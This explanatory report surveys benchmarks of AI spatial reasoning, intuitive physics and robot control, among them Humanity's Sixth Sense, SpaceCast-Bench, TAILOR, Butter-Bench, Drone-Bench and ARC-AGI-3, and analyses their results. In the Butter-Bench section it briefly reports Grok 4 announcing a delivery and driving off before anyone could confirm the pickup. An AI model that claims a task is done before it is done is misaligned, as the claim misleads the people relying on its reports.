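Models have improved more clearly at judging direction than exact distance, but they are still far from reliable. On ReconSpatial's questions about direction relative to the camera, GPT-6 Astra answered 53.3% correctly, up from 34.4% for GPT-5.5. On its questions about direction relative to an object, GPT-6 Astra answered 50.8% correctly, up from 41.3%.

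Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's Metric score rose by 18.1 points when they gave it each object's true distance along the camera's line of sight. Showing it a rendering of its own reconstruction and asking for a revision did not help. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models could choose the correct layout from two candidates at least 95% of the time when they had the photographs. Choosing between two finished layouts is much easier than correcting many positions, sizes and angles at once.

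### Recognising a place from a new side

Frey tested cognitive maps with a multiple-choice task based on the Four Mountains Test, which doctors use to detect damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. A model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then four more pictures, and must choose the one that shows the same place. The colours and textures always change, so the model can identify the place only by the arrangement of the peaks. In 80 of the 100 trials, the camera also moves 45 to 180 degrees around the landscape.

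A human observer got 82% of these 80 trials right, compared with 39% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 31% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Chance is 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every place when the camera didn't move, so it could see the landscapes well enough. Both models are lighter than their makers' best. On Blueprint-Bench 2, Luna scores 0.226 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.336.

The difficulty depended on how similar the wrong options were. Frey measured the difference between two landscapes *i* and *j* as

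$$D(i,j)=\min_{\varphi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert R(\varphi)\,p_{ik}-p_{jk}\rVert$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the position of peak *k* in landscape *i*, *K* is the number of peaks and *R*(φ) turns a landscape by the angle φ. *D* is the average distance between matching peaks after turning one landscape to fit the other as closely as possible. In the original trials, the closest wrong option typically differed by 6.8 metres. When Frey raised this to 31.4 metres, Gemini's accuracy on the rotated trials rose to 85% and Luna's to 55%.

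Frey concludes that these models have a coarse cognitive map. The jump in Gemini's score is good evidence that it retains some of the layout. The figure in metres is less informative, because a picture of a landscape twice as large would look the same. The relative similarity of the options is more informative. The 6.8-metre options came from the most similar tenth of landscapes and the 31.4-metre options from the middle of the range, so Gemini could tell a place from an ordinary alternative but not from a close match. The comparison with people is also based on only one observer.

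The 16 models together did worst when the camera moved by 135 degrees, with 15% correct, which is below chance. Accuracy rose to 23% at 180 degrees. Frey suggests that models may be matching the landscape against a mirror image of the original. If so, Blueprint-Bench 2 may hide a weakness by accepting mirrored plans.

### Making a map and using it

A model may give bad directions because its map is wrong or because it plans poorly from a correct map. Wu and colleagues separated these causes with a version of the exact-text control. Each model had to plan a path across a room, avoiding the furniture and ending within a metre of a target. It worked from the photographs alone, from a map of boxes it had made, or from the correct map. The table shows the percentage of successful paths.

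| | Photographs only | Own map | Correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 35.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6 | 15.6 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.8 | 18.2 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.5 | 11.0 | 66.2 |

Writing down a map first helped three of the four models, but replacing that map with the correct one helped far more, by 55 to 70 points. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from getting the layout wrong. Even with the correct map, Qwen3.8-Max failed on about a third of the paths, so it also had trouble planning.

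Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026), in *FloorplanQA*, reached a different conclusion about planning. Given floor plans as structured text, the models handled distances and angles in simple rooms, but often failed to find free space, fit in furniture or plan a path. Letting them run code fixed the arithmetic but worsened their results on some of the planning tasks. The two tests had different requirements, since Wu and colleagues allowed small sideways errors and accepted any path that avoided collisions. A correct map is enough for GPT-6 Astra to cross a room, but fitting a wardrobe into that room also requires working out which parts of the floor are empty, which a list of the room's objects does not directly show.

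## Predicting what happens physically

Intuitive physics is everyday judgement of what objects will do, without calculation. Most adults can see that a cup sticking out over the edge of a table is about to fall, even if they don't know its weight. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo et al.) calls an inference intuitive when it is fast and automatic, draws on everyday experience, and comes easily even to someone who could not explain it.

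A physics problem tests something else. If a cup falls from a table 0.75 metres high, it reaches the floor after

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.75}{9.8}}\approx 0.39\ \text{seconds}$$

where *h* is the height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The question has already picked out the one number that matters, so a model only has to know the formula. With a photograph of the table, the model must notice the cup, see how far it sticks out and judge whether the table still supports it. A high score on written physics questions is therefore weak evidence of intuitive physics.

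### Fit, support, past and future

Suppose an envelope lies on a table under a book, and a cup stands on the book. Someone who wants the envelope has to make several kinds of judgement about the pile.

Judging what fits means comparing sizes and gaps, for example to decide whether the book and cup together would slide under a low shelf. The shelf and the cup may be at different distances from the camera, so comparing their sizes in the picture is not enough.

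If a cup rests on a book, pulling the book also moves the cup and may tip it over. Predicting this requires judging that the book supports the cup. That judgement depends partly on depth, because a cup standing behind a book can look in a photograph as if it were on top of it.

Predicting what happens next means reasoning from the present arrangement to its result, while working out what happened before means reasoning back from traces. For example, a damp ring on the cover suggests that someone has already moved the cup.

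The past is often less certain than the near future, because different events can leave the same trace. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is about what caused a pile of debris shown in a picture. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake had probably toppled some gravestones. The reference answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. Astra's explanation was physically possible but overconfident.

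### What Humanity's Sixth Sense found

The start-up Elorian and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released *Humanity's Sixth Sense* in October 2026. Its 522 questions cover 288 images and 234 video clips. About 70% of the questions have only one point in the rubric. The others have more than one and give no partial credit, so an answer with two of three facts correct gets no credit.

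The writers had to avoid questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge. They also had to avoid questions that an enlarged crop of the picture would settle, because those test eyesight. At least one question breaks the second rule, because deciding whether the actors in white costumes on a stage are touching any of the others mostly requires looking closely.

On the 176 physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, about the same gap as on the whole test. On the 134 questions about time and causes, people scored 97.0% and Astra 58.2%. Astra scored lowest on social questions, with 46.1% against 89.1% for people, so it also has difficulty outside physics.

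The table breaks down the questions most relevant to physical prediction. In this comparison, each model answered each question once, at the highest reasoning effort Guo and colleagues tried for that model. The last column gives the most common error among 24 models.

| What the question asks | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Most common error (share of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
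| What happened before | 50 | 56% | 48% | Misidentifying an object or person (23%) |
| What is causing the present motion or change | 33 | 61% | 45% | Missing the decisive cue (47%) |
| What comes next | 51 | 53% | 43% | Misreading which way something faces (42%) |
| What is hidden, including weights and forces | 58 | 60% | 40% | Misjudging a hidden quantity (44%) |
| What fits or works together | 41 | 56% | 56% | Misjudging size, distance or fit (62%) |
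| What someone or something can reach | 27 | 22% | 59% | Misjudging size, distance or fit (56%) |
| What would follow from a change | 70 | 47% | 59% | Taking overlap in the picture for alignment in space (28%) |

The two models have different weak points. On questions about reach, Astra got 6 of 27 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 16. Astra scored between 22% and 26% at all four effort settings, so an unlucky run doesn't explain its low score, but 27 questions are too few to measure the difference between the models well.

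Several of the errors come from misreading the scene and have little to do with physical laws. When asked what a fish would hit if it kept swimming on its current path, Astra named the coral ahead, but the fish was pointing down at the sand. When asked whether a plough's chains were bearing its weight, Astra said they hung slack, but the reference answer describes them as straight and taut. In both cases Astra's conclusion follows from its description of the scene.

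Other questions require imagining a change. In one, the image shows leaning books on a shelf, and the question is whether two more would fit before a separator. Astra answered no because the last book was almost against the separator, but pushing the books upright would have made room. In another, a robot is upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen to it for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that the robot needed power and a program, but not that it had to be turned over.

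Astra scored 6.6% in the blind control. It got 67 of the 522 questions right at least once but only 4 right on all three attempts, as would be expected from lucky guesses. On one question about which side of a player a puck had passed, Astra guessed correctly without the video, then answered wrongly on all three attempts with it.

The wording of some questions gives away the answer. One question mentions rescue workers clearing a "muddy channel" and asks what process created it. Without the picture, Astra answered that a flash flood had created the channel, and it invented torn-away banks and uprooted trees as evidence.

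Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since moved to the top of the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. On 22 October 2026 its score was 55.4% ± 4.2 points. It leads Astra by 1.8 points, or about nine questions, so the two are effectively tied. Both still score almost 40 points below people.

### Seeing, inferring and reasoning

To find out why models fail, Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 models into three families. In a perception error, the model misreads something the scene shows, such as a size or the direction a person faces. In a latent inference error, it misses or misreads something the scene only implies, such as the weight of a box or an event just before the clip. In a reasoning error, it has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion.

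Perception errors accounted for 53% of the failures, latent inference errors for 41% and reasoning errors for 5%. In the remaining cases, under 1%, the model gave no definite answer. With images, 66% of the failures were perception errors, while with videos, 57% were latent inference errors. The most common single problem with videos was that the model missed the decisive cue, which may be on screen for only a moment.

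The Russian technology site iXBT overstated the finding when it added the first two figures and reported that failures of machine vision caused 94% of the errors. Inferring an unseen weight or an earlier event from a picture requires more than vision, and many people would call it reasoning.

Some judgements in the perception family require inference. One error of this type is mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space, as Astra did with the falling "T" on the shop sign. A viewer has to infer depth from size, shadows and knowledge of how streets are laid out. Letting models crop and enlarge the images left this type of error almost unchanged, since enlarging a photograph adds no information about depth.

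The classification is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 assigned every label using the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. The published procedure does not mention showing it the image or the tested model's chain of thought. Labeling was easy when an answer included a reason, as with the slack chains. But in another case, Astra said only that a child would be "facing towards the woman's left side" after a turn. That wrong answer could have come from misreading which way the child faced at the start, which is a perception error, or from turning the child the wrong way, which is a reasoning error.

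Guo and colleagues also report that models tend to fail the same question for the same reason. For a typical question, 80% of the models that failed it received the same label. The models may share a real weakness. But Claude Opus 5 was given the same question and reference answer each time it labelled a failure, which would push it towards the same label even if the models had failed for different reasons.

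Other tests suggest that 5% is too low an estimate for reasoning errors in general. In SpinBench, GPT-5 lost about half the available marks on side views even when the question stated the starting arrangement in words. The 8,573 failures more safely support the conclusion that models often start from a wrong account of the scene. It is still unclear how much the later reasoning contributes, because when a model starts from wrong facts, we can't tell whether it would have reasoned correctly from the right ones.

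### People, companies and the size of the gap

The human score of 93.1% comes from twenty annotators, who appear to have divided the questions among themselves, with one answer per question. With 522 answers, chance variation is only about two points either way. The makeup of the group matters more. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a demographically narrow group does not make a judgement universal. Their warning is about reading people's intentions, where culture plays a large part. Culture should matter less in judging whether a car fits into a gap.

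The annotators also reported being unsure about 63 questions, but they still got 85.7% of those right, which fits the idea that people can make such judgements without being able to justify them.

Both companies behind the test may have a commercial interest in its result. Scale AI sells human-made data of the kind developers might buy to close the gap, and iXBT describes Elorian as the start-up of a former Google DeepMind researcher. This does not show that the scores are wrong, and other groups can repeat the test because the questions are public. The gap is also too large for a few disputed reference answers to explain. Independent replication would matter most for the analysis of causes, because one company's model did all the labelling.

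### Moving one object in a furnished room

The pile of envelope, book and cup comes from *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark from Zhejiang University in China. To get the envelope, a robot has to predict that sliding the book will move the cup, and so lift the cup off first.

SpaceCast-Bench has 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes. A model receives photographs of a room and a description of a change to it, and must answer a question about the changed room without photographs of the result. In an example that the Chinese technology site Leiphone gives, a bed moves 1.5 metres north and the model must give the direction of one object from another after the move.

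The correct answers come from three-dimensional scans of the rooms. Software moves the object in the scan and recalculates directions, distances and what is visible. To decide what else moves, it uses a chart of attachments in which an arrow from the book to the cup means that moving the book also moves the cup. The software follows the arrows from one object to the next, so if a second arrow runs from the cup to a spoon standing in it, moving the book moves both the cup and the spoon.

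People answered 87.2% of the questions correctly. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, and random guessing would score 25.9%. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly at each of the benchmark's three levels.

| | Room as it is | One object moved or removed | Whole room turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1 | 45.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8 | 43.2 | 66.6 |
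| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.9 | 33.7 | 22.8 |
| Random guessing | 23.8 | 27.0 | 27.4 |

The two stronger models lost about 20 points when one object moved, but none when the whole room turned. Li and colleagues suggest that a general grasp of the layout is enough to handle a turn of the whole room. The mix of questions also helps, because one of the three types about a turned room asks for a direction from an object's own standpoint, such as whether a lamp is on a sofa's left, and that direction stays the same when everything turns together.

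Qwen3.7-Plus got more than 80% of these questions right, compared with 61.2% for directions relative to the camera. Qwen3-VL-4B got 6.3% right, below the 31.6% expected from guessing, probably because it rotated the answer along with the room. When a single object moves, a model has no such shortcut and has to work out which relations change.

Surprisingly, the models did best at predicting which objects move together. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object that would move and no others. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 80.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 74.2%, while guessing would score 11.3%. Human reviewers agreed on the exact set in 91.8% of cases before resolving their disagreements. These models therefore usually predict correctly that the cup will move with the book, but they are much worse at working out where objects are afterwards.

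The attachment rule simplifies the physics by assuming that anything attached to a moving object moves with it. But a quick tug can pull a sheet of paper out from under a book and leave the book almost where it was, while a slow pull drags the book along. A tall cup on the paper may fall over. SpaceCast-Bench therefore measures how well models update positions after a change, but its scores are weak evidence of whether they can predict sliding, toppling or breaking.

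Li and colleagues also gave six of the models a written description of the room's three-dimensional structure along with the photographs. Among these six, the description raised the proprietary models' scores by an average of 30.7 points and the general-purpose open models' scores by 10.9. The gain suggests that the models have trouble recovering the layout from photographs, as in the path-planning test in the previous section. But the description also changes the task, because a model that has the position of every object can calculate the answer with coordinates and needs much less spatial intuition.

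The test that produced the 58.0% figure did not include the best models available in late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Several of the proprietary models tested were lighter ones, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Six other models, specially trained on spatial tasks, scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as guessing.

*SCP* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark, with 2,500 questions about 1,181 clips of real video. The questions cover what the scene was like before the visible part or will be like after it. All 23 models tested fell well short of people, and extrapolating over time was a particular weakness.

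### Whether a realistic clip shows knowledge of physics

Image and video generators make physical predictions by depicting events. To show a hammer hitting a nail, a generator has to depict the swing, the contact and the nail going in. It might produce a convincing clip because it has some internal representation of force and hardness, or because it was trained on thousands of similar clips and can reproduce the usual result without representing why it happens.

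Tests of familiar scenes can't distinguish between these explanations. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 scored 86% for physical accuracy on an earlier test of common interactions. The paper's own benchmark uses unusual tools. It pairs each of 80 tasks, such as tightening a screw or cracking a walnut, with five tools. One is the usual tool, and two are substitutes with the right properties, such as a coin for the screw or a heavy book for the walnut. The other two, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot, lack a property the task needs, so the picture should show the attempt failing.

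Each pairing comes with two kinds of prompt: predictive prompts, which leave the generator to work out what will happen, and descriptive prompts, which state the result it should show. Nine people rated the output of four image generators and four video generators, with three ratings for each picture or clip. The table shows how they scored Sora 2 and Nano Banana 2, an image generator from Google, on predictive prompts.

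| | Usual tool | Suitable substitute | Unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2: right objects and setting | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Nano Banana 2: right interaction and result | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| Nano Banana 2: physical realism (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Nano Banana 2: visual quality (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Sora 2: right objects and setting | 83% | 53% | 48% |
| Sora 2: right interaction and result | 72% | 49% | 45% |
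| Sora 2: physical realism (out of 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Sora 2: visual quality (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Both generators did much worse with a substitute that would also do the job. Typical failures include a book that bends like a soft object as it strikes a nail, and a sponge that slices a carrot as if it were rigid. In some clips a walnut suddenly cracks although nothing has pressed on it. Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that the generators largely memorise common interactions and do not reason from properties such as rigidity and sharpness.

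The human ratings support only part of this conclusion. If physics were the main problem, scores for the interaction should fall much further than scores for including the right objects. With a substitute, Nano Banana 2 lost 23 points on the interaction and 21 on the objects, while Sora 2 lost 23 and 30. Visual quality also fell by about as much as physical realism. Unusual combinations seem to be hard for generators to draw at all, regardless of the physics involved.

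The results with descriptive prompts support the same conclusion. Telling Nano Banana 2 what the result should be raised its interaction score with substitutes only from 55% to 60%, and Sora 2's score fell from 49% to 46%. If the generators failed mainly because they could not predict the result, including it in the prompt should have raised their scores a great deal. They fall back on familiar patterns even when the prompt gives them the result, so their pictures are a poor guide to what they can predict.

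TAILOR also has no recordings of real outcomes. A language model generated the tools and expected results, which people then checked. Raters judged whether each clip looked right, but people can miss timing errors. For example, the cup from the beginning of this section takes 0.39 seconds to fall, or about nine frames at 24 frames per second, but a clip in which it takes 14 frames might still look natural.

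For a stricter test, an experimenter can film an object falling or rolling, give a video generator the opening frames, and compare the motion it produces with the rest of the recording. *Morpheus*, a 2025 benchmark that Li, Hong and colleagues cite, uses real-world experiments to judge physical realism in generated video. Comparison with a recording suits events that the opening frames largely determine, such as a ball rolling down a ramp. A dropped plate can break in many ways, so a generated clip may differ from the recording and still be physically correct.

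In SpaceCast-Bench, Li, Su and colleagues applied a simpler standard to generated pictures, checking whether they showed the room correctly after a stated change. They had image generators draw the result for 600 questions about moving or removing one object, and gave the pictures to VLMs as extra evidence. Among the questions a VLM then answered wrongly, the picture was faulty, with objects missing, deformed or at the wrong scale, in 80.3% of cases with Qwen-Image-Edit and 38.3% with the newer GPT Image 2. The overall rate of faulty pictures may be lower, because these percentages cover only wrong answers.

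Models that answer in text can choose sensible tools without having to draw them. In *ToolDex* (2026), a dataset of people using everyday objects as improvised tools, Gemini and Qwen models often named a plausible tool but put its bounding box in the wrong place. A product that combines such a model with an image generator may therefore correctly suggest turning a screw with a coin, but fail to locate the coin on a cluttered table and draw it bending against the screw.

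## Acting in an environment

A model that controls a robot or plays a game works in a loop in which each action changes what it sees next, whereas a model that answers a question about a photograph gets one picture and gives one answer.

A robot sent to fetch a packet of butter from another room must choose where to look, because the packet may be behind a box. It must predict the effects of its actions, such as what its camera will show after a quarter turn. It must remember what it has seen, since the door leaves the camera's view as soon as the robot turns away. It must also notice its mistakes and recover from them. A question about a single photograph can test prediction, but not the other three abilities.

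### How small errors add up

Suppose the errand has ten steps, and the robot completes each one with probability *p*. If failures are independent and the robot never repairs one, the chance of completing all *n* steps is

$$P=p^{\,n},\qquad 0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps fails on about four in ten errands that take ten steps each. To complete 95% of those errands, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps.

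Retrying failed steps makes a large difference. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95), and it completes 97.5% of errands. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes 77%.

Real failures are rarely independent. A robot that is wrong about its position will probably go wrong at later steps too, and if it tries again with the same wrong map, it will fail in the same way. After some mistakes, such as driving down a staircase, the robot can't try again.

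### A robot that passes the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs gave language models control of a small wheeled robot in a real building. Andon Labs also made the floor-plan test Blueprint-Bench. A model could make the robot drive a set distance, turn by a set angle or go to coordinates on a map. It could also view the map, take photographs and send messages. Standard robot software made the map and steered around obstacles. The robot had no arms, so when it delivered butter, people had to take it from the tray. The researchers chose this simple design to leave out fine motor control, which a separate model handles in many robots.

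Each model attempted all six tasks five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for four of the six models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the exit and find the packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
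| Tell which package probably holds butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user confirms the pickup | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 67 |
| Cover a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Complete the whole errand | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 12 of its 30 runs. Each run counts for 20 points of a model's score on a task, so small differences between models mean little.

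Spatial errors were clearest on the long route. The models repeatedly chose stopping points on a straight line to the target and ignored the walls, even though they had a correct map. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% result to luck. After several failed attempts, the robot had drifted around a corner and was close enough to the kitchen to reach it in one stage.

Claude also failed to track the effect of its own turns while examining the packages. It had correctly picked out the paper bag as worth a closer look. With all three packages in view, it then turned 45 degrees to the right and lost sight of them. Turning 45 degrees back to the left would have restored the view, but Claude turned left 90 degrees twice. It then wrote that it was lost and gave up on the task.

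Other failures had little to do with space. Grok 4, a model from xAI, sent a message that it had delivered the butter and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed the pickup. No model detected that the user had left the place marked on the map. Sharrock and colleagues class this as a social failure, but failing to detect an empty spot in a photograph may also be a visual problem.

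Motor control caused some errors even on this simple robot. One model tried to photograph stairs to warn people about them, moved too far and drove off the edge. Models also often failed to tell stairs from ramps, so poor vision and poor motor control could contribute to the same fall.

After reading the models' chains of thought, Sharrock and colleagues concluded that no single weakness explained the low scores. They listed GPT-5's weakness as image understanding and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's as spatial reasoning. These labels are coarse, since GPT-5 did better than most models at identifying the butter, which depends on reading the images, but failed every attempt at the long route.

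### Flying a drone through an office

The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025. Andon Labs built and ran a later test, Drone-Bench, which includes models up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes. Each model must use a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The models write programs to fly the drone, according to the announcement in *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, so they do not steer it picture by picture.

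Andon Labs divided the job into five parts, which it tested in simulation:

| Part | What the program must do | Main ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles | Spatial |
| Localize | Find the drone's position on the map from its current view | Spatial |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it despite imprecise controls | Planning and control |
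| Detect | Find the person in the video, given a photograph of their face | Recognition |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance | Control |

The baseline came from programs that Andon Labs' staff wrote with coding agents. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. Its best runs matched or beat the baseline on every part except Reconstruct, where the best result so far is about 47% of the baseline.

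On a real drone, Fable 5's programs detected and followed a person better than the baseline did, but they could not get the drone from one room to another. Errors in the reconstruction carried over into localization and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the program had misidentified as a doorway. The drone was following a faulty map, so better flight controls alone would not have prevented the crash.

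In Butter-Bench, models planned routes that went through walls even when the map was correct. Fable 5 could plan a path in the simulation but could not build a good enough map. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in furnished rooms, where it usually planned a path successfully with a correct map but not with its own.

Anthropic calls reconstruction the missing piece and expects complete flights to become possible soon after models master it. This timeline may be too optimistic, because a flight needs all five parts to work in the same run. Even Fable 5's average results over ten simulations reached the baseline on only three parts. If each part worked in 80% of runs and failures were independent, all five would work in only 33% of runs. Anthropic estimates that models' average runs are about six months behind their best ones.

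A model that can write programs can also use geometry in place of visual judgement. In one run, Fable 5 estimated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by finding the point where the lines between the floor tiles would meet. The test covers only one office, with slow drones and few people, so it can't show how well such methods work elsewhere.

A model that steers a robot directly also has to react quickly enough. In other robotics tests, Anthropic paused the simulator while the model decided what to do, because many attempts would otherwise have failed from slow reactions alone. Pausing measures the model's judgement better, but overstates what the model could do with a robot that keeps moving.

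### Google's robot models

Google divides the work between two kinds of model. Its Gemini Robotics-ER models, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning", plan a task and check its progress. A separate vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and instructions into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the current pair, which Google released in July. According to *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the planning model is a vision-language model (VLM) built on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text.

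Google's published results therefore mix tests of answering questions about pictures with tests of robot actions. The table separates the two. Its results for the oldest model come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, and those for its successor come from *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). The success rates for the On-Device model, a small VLA that runs on the robot, come from Google DeepMind (2026).

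| Model | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Average of 62.8 on 15 academic benchmarks | Questions about images and video |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 57.4% on judging how far a task has progressed | Questions about video |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 91.3% on finding the moment when an event happens | Questions about video |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Better than ER 1.6 in three control modes | Directing a real or simulated robot |
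| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Up to 53.3% success on one new type of robot and 75.6% on another | Actions by a robot |

On the 15 benchmarks, which include MindCube and VSI-Bench, ER 1.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (60.6) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.3). Its lead on the benchmark questions did not carry over to the robot in Butter-Bench, where it succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, compared with 9 for GPT-5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These Butter-Bench differences are small enough to be chance, so they do not show that Google's special training did harm.

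Google added gauge reading to Gemini Robotics ER-1.6, a task that again consists of answering a question about an image (*Gemini Robotics ER-1.6 enhances reasoning to help robots navigate real-world tasks*, 2026). The model did no better than a random baseline at drawing floor plans from photographs.

ER 2's two video tests measure abilities a robot needs to recover from mistakes. In the progress test, the model assigns each frame to one of five stages, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. Guessing would score 20% if the stages were equally common. In the other test, the model identifies when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, and its average error is 0.96 seconds. A robot that stops pouring a second late may spill the coffee even if the model has recognised the right event.

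Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, so the ability to recover from mistakes matters. A robot that got 99.5% of its decisions right would get through 200 decisions without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The comparison of ER 2 with ER 1.6 tests something closer to acting. Each model directed a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person who moved the robot by remote control. ER 2 did better in all three modes. The trials with a person are especially informative because a skilled operator makes few motor errors, so the errors that remain are mainly in the model's plan.

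The On-Device results measure actions, but a success rate alone cannot show whether a robot failed because it misjudged a position or fumbled its grip. Success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate as the hours of training data per task increased. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that Google's release contains no independent test results.

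### Discovering the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 tests a repeated cycle of observing and acting, but without a robot. It has 135 turn-based games in small grid worlds. Players receive no instructions, so they have to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes its aim as measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar environments.

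People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for the level. If the model needs 100, it scores 1%. Text in the chain of thought does not count as an action. Later levels carry more weight.

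A model that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the human player on each one would score about 63%, so a score is not the share of games solved.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
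| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not listed | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not listed | 100.00% |

An April revision raised Claude Opus 4.6's March score from 0.25% to 0.50%, making it the best of the early results. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which has no column for the harness, so it is unclear whether to compare them with Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

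Smaller models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, even when they do well on static puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where models infer a pattern from examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Strict scoring of extra actions explains part of the gap, but its size suggests that exploring and planning also add considerable difficulty.

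Some of the frontier models' gains may come from training on this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

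### Notes and maps outside the model

One ARC-AGI-3 game shows how much a harness can affect a model's performance. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. One setting kept that reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarized old material when the record grew too long.

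GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% overall with these settings and 7.8% on the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI describes a tripling, so the two scores may not come from exactly comparable runs.

The model was the same in both cases. Without its earlier reasoning, it had to work out again after each move what the controls did and what it had been trying to do. The retained text can partly serve as memory, including memory of where things are and which routes are blocked.

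A harness can also supply the equivalent of a map. "The Duck", which won a prize for open-source solutions to ARC-AGI-3, converts the state of the game into Python variables (ARC Prize, 2026). Its small language model can then look up positions by running code, so it doesn't need to remember them.

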